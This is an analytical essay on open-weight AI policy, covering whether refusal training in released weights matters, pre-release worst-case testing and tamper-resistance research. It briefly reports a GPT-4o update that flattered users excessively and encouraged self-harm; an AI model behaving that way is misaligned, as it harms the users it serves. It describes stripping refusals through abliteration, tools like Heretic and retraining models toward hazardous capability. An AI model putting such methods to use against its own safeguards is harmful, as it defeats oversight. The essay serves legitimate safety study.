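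This conclusion concerns closed models, and the safeguards it refers to are system-level guardrails. Saxe makes a different case for releasing stronger American open-weight models. He concedes that they would give attackers "more capability in the shadows". But he thinks it would be much more dangerous for democracies to run their servers with models under Chinese control, which is likely if American developers abandon the open-weight market. Someone who doubts that danger could accept everything he says about defenders and still oppose releasing the weights.

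Saxe also appeals to history. In June 2026, after the American government blocked the release of a powerful Anthropic model, he wrote *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. It recalls earlier disputes over security tools, including Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into computers, and fuzzing, which bombards a program with unusual inputs to expose its flaws. People feared both, but by his account both ended up benefiting defenders. He added that he would support locking down a model if the evidence pointed that way.

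According to Fortune (2026), a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft made a broader version of the argument in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it opposes a ban. It argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. It adds that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter asks the government to widen access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models.

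The signatories do not show that defenders need downloadable weights. A closed developer could give vetted defenders an equally capable and more recent model. Downloading the weights gives defenders more control, since they can keep sensitive data in-house and work without a provider's permission, but it does not give them a more capable model.

The obvious objection is that wide access also helps attackers, perhaps more than it helps defenders. An attacker needs only one opening, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan, who share much of Saxe's outlook, point out that attackers can cause harm with new technology without going through the slow adoption process that organisations do. They recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might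 upset the balance between attack and defence again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

Saxe is less sure that attackers will move faster. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, he saw no reason to expect a ransomware gang in Belarus to adopt AI sooner than the consulting firm Deloitte. He said defenders have so far used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still rely mostly on deceiving people and exploiting publicly known flaws. But he also said it was reasonable to expect cybercrime to get a lot worse over the next few years. He described regional hospital networks that might have only one or two security staff, and imagined governments spending as much as a billion dollars to turn open-weight models into weapons.

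These remarks make one of his arguments from July look weak. He had written that widely available AI had not yet caused a disaster, which he took as a sign that defenders were coping. But he told ChinaTalk that in 18 months models had gone from "basically a joke" at hacking to superhuman at finding flaws. The absence of a disaster while models were mostly poor at hacking is weak evidence of what will happen once they are good at it. His argument about fixing flaws before release is stronger, but that approach helps only where someone has the staff and money to fix them.

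### The interests behind the letter

The signatories of the July letter had commercial reasons to sign. The letter appeared four days after news that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, and none of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Many earn money when others use open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft rents out computing power, Hugging Face hosts the files and Mistral makes open-weight models. Mowshowitz describes the letter as an attempt to make other companies' products cheap so that people buy more of the signatories' own.

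The companies missing from the original list had interests too. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from a crackdown. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed within days. Mowshowitz dismisses their signing as a gesture that required no sacrifice. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights help defenders more than attackers. By 3 August the list had passed 270 names, according to Microsoft.

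Saxe also has a stake, since he recently co-founded a company called Abundant Security. These interests don't refute the arguments, but they make the number of signatures poor evidence for them.

### Who makes the strong claim

Most of the people who make these arguments hold only the moderate claim. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their point "is not that red teaming or aligning models is useless" (red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Ng wants some refusals. Saxe told ChinaTalk that the weights themselves need aligning, although he was talking about agents that misbehave on their own, not people who misuse them. The security blog Educated Guesswork describes guardrails as modestly effective in hosted models. It recommends focusing on the downstream effects of misuse because sophisticated users can switch to open models. The July letter states no position on refusal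 training.

Weidmann comes closest to the strong claim, since he treats refusals as censorship and built a tool to remove them. Mona Wang and Kerem Göksel state the underlying idea in the title of their essay, *AI Alignment Is Censorship*. Ball and Hackemann stop short of this, warning that others could misuse alignment techniques and calling for a discussion of that risk. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* alleges a narrower harm, that refusals slow defenders while attackers pick a model that doesn't refuse. Cisco, which owns Talos, later signed the July letter.

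The two halves of the strong claim, that refusal is useless and that it silences people, are in tension. If anyone can strip refusal out in minutes, it can't do much to silence people who run their own copies. The harm falls instead on people who use closed services or don't know that an altered version exists. So refusal in open weights still has some use, because it stops people who act on impulse and would not look for an altered copy, though it is unlikely to stop anyone determined.

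## The case for building guardrails into the weights

Refusal training is easy to remove, so some people conclude that developers should abandon it. Others argue that developers should instead build stronger guardrails into the weights, because once they have published a model, they can influence what people do with it only through the weights.

### The developer's last influence

A developer's own filters and monitoring aren't part of the weights it releases. It can publish a filter alongside the model, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI wrote in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain its open-weight models to bypass refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke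 access.

Licences don't make up for missing guardrails. Many open-weight models come with permissive licences, which give everyone broad rights to use, change and share them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that such licences leave little legal room to restrict use. Stricter licences are hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the example of Meta's Llama models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

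Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training, which is built into the weights, is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. Some of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, so this view comes partly from within the open-weight industry.

But the last guardrail available may not be effective. If anyone can remove refusals for a few dollars, a developer that relies on them may be protecting its reputation more than the public. Supporters therefore have to show either that removable guardrails still do some good or that developers can make them much harder to remove.

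### No way to take a model back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it offered through ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to switch to it.

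Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes everything a developer does before release more important. The developer still has some weak remedies after release. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute mentions halting downloads to slow the model's spread and offering a safer replacement so that people abandon the old model sooner.

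Because a release can't be undone, developers also have a reason to err on the side of too much refusal. Users can edit unwanted refusals out of their own copies of an open-weight model, but the developer can't add missing ones to copies that other people hold. Taken further, though, the same reasoning is an argument against releasing the weights at all.

### People who never alter a model

Most discussion of altered models concerns people who want to misuse them. Tse and colleagues also consider ordinary users, who don't modify weights, though some use jailbreaks they find online. Bengio and colleagues write that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. These people get whatever behaviour the developer trained into the model.

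Suppose a small company builds a homework app on an open-weight model and adds no filters. If a pupil asks the app how to hurt a classmate, the only guardrail is the model's refusal training, which protects the classmate as well as the pupil. OpenAI warns that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. Some of them won't add any, and their customers will depend on the guardrails built into the model.

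Retraining can weaken this protection by accident. Businesses often retrain a model on their own data to suit it to a task, and research that Tse and colleagues cite found that even common, harmless datasets can weaken refusals. Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the change. So default refusals work best for people who use a model exactly as the developer published it.

### Who answers for the model

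Another argument is that a company should be responsible for the safety of what it ships, as a carmaker is. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds some support for this in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and makes commercial suppliers liable for defects even when they were not at fault. On the paper's reading, companies that distribute, host or retrain open-weight models could have to pay for foreseeable harm if their safeguards were defective or missing.

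With so many altered models in circulation, a developer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the removal of its guardrails. Yet according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures don't suggest that developers comprehensively test what their models can do without safeguards.

The legal case is uncertain. The directive covers commercial supply, so it may not apply to a hobbyist who posts an altered model for free. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, someone who changes a model enough becomes its legal "provider", which could shift responsibility away from the original developer. Tse and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues both consider it unsettled who is accountable when someone alters an open-weight model and uses it to cause harm.

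### One edit, thousands of downloads

According to the friction argument, even a weak barrier prevents some harm, because some people will give up at the first refusal. The UK AI Security Institute similarly considers the filters that developers publish alongside open weights useful against accidents and unsophisticated actors, even though users can trivially disable them. Refusal training is harder to remove than a separate filter, so it should deter at least as many people.

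People who want an altered model don't have to make one, because they can download one from someone who has already removed the refusals. 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 original altered models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Others had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, mostly in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. Three accounts posted 52% of these copies. Deleting an original doesn't delete its copies, because they are in separate accounts and on more than one site.

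*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That average overstates a typical model's popularity, since the tenth most downloaded had more than 2.5 million downloads. The total is still about 179 million downloads, while people altered models a few thousand times. Some users don't need to download anything. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention connecting to the messaging service Telegram, where people can chat with an altered model as they would with a friend.

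The remaining obstacle is the effort of finding an altered copy and getting it to run, and there is some evidence that this effort matters. 10a Labs counted about 30 new applications a month built around uncensored models in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began before the biggest surge in the supply of altered models, and coincided with the arrival of easier ways to install them. If convenience affects even programmers who have already decided to use an uncensored model, it probably affects casual users more. But the timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused the growth, and installation is still getting easier.

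Refusal training still matters for impulsive users and for people who use an app that someone else built on the original model, but a person willing to spend an evening searching can get around it. The hardware needed to run the largest models is another obstacle, but it would exist without refusal training.

### From refusing to not knowing

Partly for this reason, supporters of model-level guardrails increasingly favour filtering a model's training data over training it to refuse requests, because abliteration can't restore knowledge that a model never had. The UK AI Security Institute ranks filtering as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights, along with audits that give outsiders full access to the model.

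Casper and colleagues report that hazardous knowledge is difficult to delete once a model has learned it, though developers would find that more convenient than filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on filtered biology data withstood hostile retraining more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training. Results depend on how developers filter the data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering ineffective.

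Filtering partly repairs the friction argument, because a person who wants the missing knowledge back has to find suitable material and retrain the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues think the material may be a bigger obstacle than the computing power. A well-known set of documents and test questions about relatively harmless biology cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Filtering therefore reduces the number of people who can make the first dangerous copy, but it doesn't slow the spread of that copy, which its makers could post for everyone else, just as people now post abliterated models.

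Filtering also works against fewer kinds of harm than refusal does. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise technical knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. A model can write a phishing email without any rare knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider whether filtering can remove cyberattack skills without also removing defensive ones an open question. For now, filtering is mainly a proposal for biology and perhaps a few similar fields.

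### What biologists would lose

O'Brien and colleagues defined unwanted knowledge using a benchmark that covers topics such as virology and viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Vectors are used in medicine, including in gene therapy, so a model without knowledge of them is less helpful to the scientists who develop these treatments.

Filters also remove material that nobody considers dangerous. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen", which removed more than 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, the team also tried having a second model review the flagged documents, which reduced the share discarded from about 9% to 5%. The team deliberately filtered too much and saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Excess filtering therefore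 mostly affects people who work on topics close to the forbidden ones, such as vaccine researchers.

Those researchers can't fix the problem as easily as they could fix an unwanted refusal, but they can give the model relevant papers along with a question. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information supplied this way. They suggest that providers could offer databases of sensitive knowledge only to trusted users. A laboratory with its own copy of the model could use its own library.

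An attacker with the right papers could do the same. How much this matters depends on whether a model that never studied a subject is worse at finding and using such papers. It might be, since human experts search the literature better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models. A larger handicap would make filtering more effective against attackers but also more of a hindrance to scientific research.

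### What supporters recommend

Few supporters of built-in guardrails would rely on them alone. Bengio and colleagues wrote their review to inform governments, so they make no specific policy recommendations, but they write that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks. They describe filtering, access for auditors before release, and gradual release to larger groups as ways to reduce those risks. They say the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous.

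Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, go further and propose a system of tiers. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and publish testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models could remain open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. If a model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as researchers need approval to use medical databases such as UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with it in a controlled environment without access to the weights.

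They also want developers and funders to invest in building safety "directly into the weights", through methods such as training that makes models resist tampering, encryption that would let only authorised people modify a model, and techniques for erasing dangerous knowledge. They call these methods early-stage and technically demanding. Because some misuse will happen anyway, they want governments to set up teams that track AI-enabled attacks and to tighten oversight of laboratory equipment and the ingredients for weapons.

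Their last rule is the strictest: "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." With today's methods, this rule and the restricted downloads would do more to contain a dangerous model than anything a developer could put in its weights. Both depend on someone finding out before release how dangerous the model is, including what it can do after an attacker alters it.

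## The case for testing each model before its weights are released

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes a newsletter on AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on 2 May 2024 with an essay titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought they made important points, but he argued that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, he wrote, so blanket statements that rule out one or the other are unhelpful.

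Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, so the dispute is largely about how many exceptions there are. The number depends partly on what a model can do. A guardrail in the weights does little against phishing, but it could do more against someone who wants to make a pathogen, though only if the model is capable enough to help. A developer who accepts O'Keefe's view therefore has to find out what a model can do before choosing its safeguards.

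*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on the training data, the weights and the finished system, because each kind fails in its own way when used alone. The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on the first two, so the decision whether to release the weights matters more.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. He explained his position in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the date on the industry's open letter. He also wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

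Amodei thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, but he wants their risk to be tested rather than assumed. New methods might also make them safer, and he mentioned research on modular training by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio.

He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and gave biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Software is easier to defend, because millions of computers can download a patch within days of someone writing it. Saxe's argument that defenders have the advantage could therefore be right about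 hacking but not about biology.

In a second post, published in May 2024, O'Keefe argued that widespread access to technologies that favour defence can still increase risk. For example, a tool that prevents nine burglaries for every crime it makes possible favours defence, but giving it to everyone is a bad idea if that one crime is a deliberate pandemic.

Amodei wants to use pre-release testing to determine who benefits more, but tests can answer only part of that question. They can measure how much a model helps a novice, but not how fast factories will produce a vaccine or how many hospitals will install a patch. Testers have to make assumptions about those defences to turn a score into an estimate of harm.

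### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so rules that restrict open ones would help its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the White House AI adviser David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model. Forkast, a trade news site, argued that mandatory testing would replace a ban with costly compliance rules that favour established companies.

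Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. He opposes the ban because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing crimes. He also wants the same tests for closed models, including Anthropic's, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models made by startups and universities.

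This is a good answer to the claim that he wants to outlaw competitors' products, but identical tests can still have unequal effects. If two models are equally good at helping someone make a weapon, the developer of the closed one may be able to pass by adding filters and monitoring its users. The developer of the open one can't rely on either, so its model stays off the market. That is the right result if unmonitored copies are more dangerous, but it also suits Anthropic.

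Anthropic's interest is a reason for someone other than AI companies to write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a similar point about Amodei's later proposals to slow AI development. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

### Testing a model without its refusals

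Developers of open-weight models often report how rarely the released version complies with harmful requests, but that rate is a poor guide to how an altered copy will behave. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which researchers at FAR.AI published with free software in July 2025, tests a model before and after removing its refusals. The software removes them by abliteration or by retraining the model on 51 harmful requests paired with full answers.

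It then takes two measurements. Compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, from a set of 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. Accuracy is the share of correct answers to nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that test related knowledge. The software checks which of the four options the model considers most probable, so it gets an answer even from a model that would rather refuse. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of what the researchers call effective dangerous capabilities:

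effective dangerous capabilities = compliance × accuracy

The "safety gap" is the difference between this figure for the altered model and for the original.

The researchers tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%. Removing refusals barely changed accuracy, but it raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from typically less than 5% to up to 95%.

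If the smallest and largest models each answered 5% of harmful requests, they would look almost equally safe, with scores of about 0.03 and 0.04. If each answered 95%, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. Testing only the original models would therefore miss the extra danger of the larger one. The gap also grew with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family, although two families are too few to establish a general rule.

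These scores aren't probabilities of an attack. The researchers acknowledge that the method may overstate the danger, because picking the right option on a harmless question is easier than giving someone a workable plan. A model that complied with every request but guessed every answer would score 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. But the toolkit may also understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve, because it doesn't train models in new dangerous skills.

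### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it to cause harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing, then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised training data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the resources to build a comparable model from scratch.

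The training reduced refusals to nearly zero without making the model less capable in general. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model scored higher than the roughly 20% that the researchers estimated for human experts. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for this.

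The researchers trained the model to hack using 264 challenges from security competitions, but its improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no model in the study completed an attack without hints. Removing refusals made no difference on the hacking tests because the original model had never refused them. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early.

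OpenAI based its release decision on two questions. One was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, a threshold in the company's safety policy. For biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the threshold. The retrained model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed under the threshold, on every in-house biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well.

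The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model compared, and on SecureBio's tests it beat a DeepSeek model by about three to five points. But on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already performed at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

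Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, which would probably have scored higher with retraining. The study therefore probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the case for releasing it. The conclusion about the High threshold is less secure. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and that attackers might get more out of the model with better software or by restoring material that OpenAI had filtered out.

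Comparing a model with its rivals also has a built-in weakness. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, open-weight models can gradually become dangerous without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do without it.

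The reassuring result for gpt-oss is also weak evidence about newer models. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose very real cybersecurity risks. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months, so developers can't assume that retraining a model for hacking will achieve as little as it did in 2025.

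### Who sets the threshold

Amodei described mandatory testing as close to a consensus, but people may agree on the principle and disagree on the details. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing but that the "right version matters a lot", according to Mowshowitz. In his July statement, Amodei doesn't specify how capable a model must be to need a test or what result should prevent its release.

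Anthropic (2026) answered the first of these more precisely in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The rules would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows it before testing begins, but it's only loosely related to danger. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing a threshold. When Anthropic endorsed a California bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, it conceded that some powerful models might not be covered. The spending and revenue thresholds Anthropic itself proposed would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based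 on capability may eventually make sense, but regulators would then need a preliminary test to decide which models require full testing.

Under Anthropic's framework, developers would test their own models and hire independent evaluators to check the results. The company admits that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet and that developers might shop around for lenient evaluators, so it suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the major labs already test their models and use outside testers, but he doubts that these tests or audits have any power to constrain the labs.

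The framework has an important gap: its rules do not separately require developers to test open-weight models with their refusals removed. Evaluators would judge whether models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe after taking active safeguards into account. This makes sense for a hosted service, where the safeguards stay in place. But if an evaluator counted an open-weight model's refusals as a safeguard, the result would be as misleading as the ordinary tests that FAR.AI criticised.

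### When a model fails

Amodei compares AI models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. In June 2026 the American government objected to a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported that the company's models remained offline while the two sides negotiated. Nobody could have taken a model offline after its weights were published, so an open-weight model has to pass its tests before release.

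Most of the penalties in Anthropic's framework would come too late for open weights. They include fines, bans on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on access to models already in use. To prevent abuse of power, the company suggests that the agency might have to seek these penalties in court, with temporary orders available for imminent dangers. That is a reasonable protection against political favouritism, but thousands of people could download a model before a judge heard the case.

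The Fable dispute also shows that the effect of testing depends heavily on the standard models must meet. Anthropic argued that the government's standard would essentially halt all new releases if applied to the whole industry. If a model failed simply because it could be jailbroken, every open-weight model that relies on refusal training would fail. It would be fairer to test what a model can do without its refusals and allow its release if that isn't dangerous. A developer whose model fails could still offer it through a hosted service, or remove the dangerous knowledge and test it again.

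Amodei has since called for broader powers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that on 30 November he proposed letting authorities stop companies from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. This would reduce the danger that someone steals the weights of a model too risky to publish.

### Developers in other countries

The strongest open-weight model is Chinese, so tests that apply only to American developers would miss it. *The Frontier Act*, a US House bill from July 2026, defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify and copy in interstate or foreign commerce. This appears to cover releasing weights, but an American legal definition can't make a Chinese company submit its models for testing.

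Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese Communist Party took part. He thinks the Party might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because they threaten China too. He argues against banning Chinese models because an attacker would ignore the ban. The same attacker could just as easily download an untested model, so he needs China's cooperation on testing.

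LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if the United States paused AI development alone, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. Testing is much less drastic than a pause, but the same problem arises whenever American developers withhold a model and Chinese developers publish a similar one. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures might slow foreign developers, but they wouldn't show whether a particular model was safe to release.

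Cooperation between the United States and China has barely begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is far less than joint testing. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reported that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled. Democrats may revive it when they take control of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may oppose them.

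## Can a guardrail in the weights survive deliberate alteration?

A developer whose model fails a safety test could still publish the weights if they contained a guardrail that nobody could remove. Casper and colleagues think such a guardrail is impossible. They write that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes too much trouble. Tamper resistance, which is how well a guardrail in the weights survives deliberate changes, is therefore a matter of how much computing power, skill and material someone needs to turn a safe model into a dangerous one.

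How hard a guardrail is to undo depends on what it removes from the model. Refusal training removes a model's willingness to answer but leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to make the model willing again. Other methods try to remove the ability to answer, either by erasing dangerous knowledge or by never teaching it. If they work, an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge. So far, teaching a model knowledge it never learned has proved much harder than restoring its willingness to answer, but most of the evidence comes from biology.

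### Do newer models keep their refusals?

Refusal training might become more durable as developers improve it, and Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, believes it already has. He reports that standard abliteration usually removes refusals easily from older models but tends to be "woefully inadequate" against the latest ones. He has since developed a different kind of edit, so he has some stake in the claim.

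In November 2026 Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, published what may be the first independent test of it. The study compared five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release, and used Heretic to remove refusals from all ten. Some of the edits were direction-based, which estimate one or more refusal directions and suppress them. The other, Weidmann's, was optimisation-based, which searches for weight changes that stop refusals without first estimating a direction. Young then gave every model 972 harmful requests set aside for testing, and WildGuard, a separate AI model, judged whether each reply was a refusal.

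The table shows how the share of refused requests changed from the older release to the newer one, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
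| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusals do not appear to be getting harder to remove in general. The two Qwen pairs were the only ones in which the newer model kept more refusals than the older one after each kind of edit, and those newer models already refused 13 and 16 points more before editing. The newer Mistral model also refused much more often than its predecessor before editing, but each kind of edit eliminated the difference.

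The OLMo pair is the best evidence for Weidmann's claim. The two original models refused about equally often, but direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer one. Weidmann's own edit worked slightly better on the newer model than on the older. The small rise for Gemma after direction-based edits is less convincing because it depends on the choice of test requests. Young compiled 200 of the 972 requests from collections of requests for malicious code. On those, the newer Gemma's refusal rate after the edits was 49 percentage points higher than the older one's, but on the requests from public test sets it was 7 points lower.

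Chance also affected the results. Heretic searches for a good edit partly at random, and Young repeated the search only for the small Qwen pair. The second run changed the share of refusals by 9.4 points in the median case and by 25.2 in the most extreme one, and the 14.2-point rise after the optimisation-based edit disappeared. The 34.4-point rise in the larger Qwen pair rests on a single run for each model, so it may also be partly due to chance. Young estimated this variation in two ways, and only the OLMo rise after direction-based edits was too large to be explained by chance under both estimates.

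Every figure depends on WildGuard, an AI judge that Young did not check against human judgement. The same developer made WildGuard and the OLMo models, and OLMo's training data include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset behind WildGuard. With a second AI judge, the OLMo rise was 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so the finding doesn't depend on that connection. Counting refusals also overstates how helpful the edited models became. In the four larger pairs, another classifier rated only about three quarters of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful.

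The fixed search budget matters more for judging how safe these models are. Young allowed 100 attempts per search and chose only among edits that barely changed the model's responses to harmless requests, but attackers can keep trying for as long as they like. Young's best edit of the newer OLMo model left it refusing 10.8% of requests, while a public altered copy made by someone else refused only 0.7%. For the newer large Qwen model, the figures were 14.0% and 1.4%. On tests of general ability, both public copies scored on average within a point of the originals. The release that looked most resistant in the comparison therefore has a capable public copy that almost never refuses.

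### Training refusal to survive the edit

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues tried to make refusal more durable in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025). They suspected that ordinary refusals are easy to remove because they are short and sound alike, which concentrates them in one internal signal, so they trained three small models to refuse at greater length. When asked how to fake an email address, for example, such a model describes the practice in neutral terms, declines to help, and then explains why it would be wrong. The training set contained 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers to harmless requests.

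After abliteration, the models with ordinary refusals declined only 14% to 21% of harmful requests, while the models with extended refusals still declined 91% to 97%. The extra training lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge by about one point. Abliteration lowered the scores of two of them by about five more points, a larger drop than in the ordinary models.

These figures may overstate how well the method works. An AI judge sorted the replies into safe and unsafe, and an incoherent reply would count as safe. After the edit, about 11% of the Llama-2 model's replies were incoherent. The largest of the three models had 7 billion parameters, and the team tested only one kind of edit.

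Varying the wording of refusals may help too. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) trained models to begin refusals in either 8 or 16 different ways. At the most vulnerable point in training, removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate by 55 percentage points with 8 openings and by 37.5 with 16. Young suggests that something similar could explain the newer OLMo model's resistance, but did not test this.

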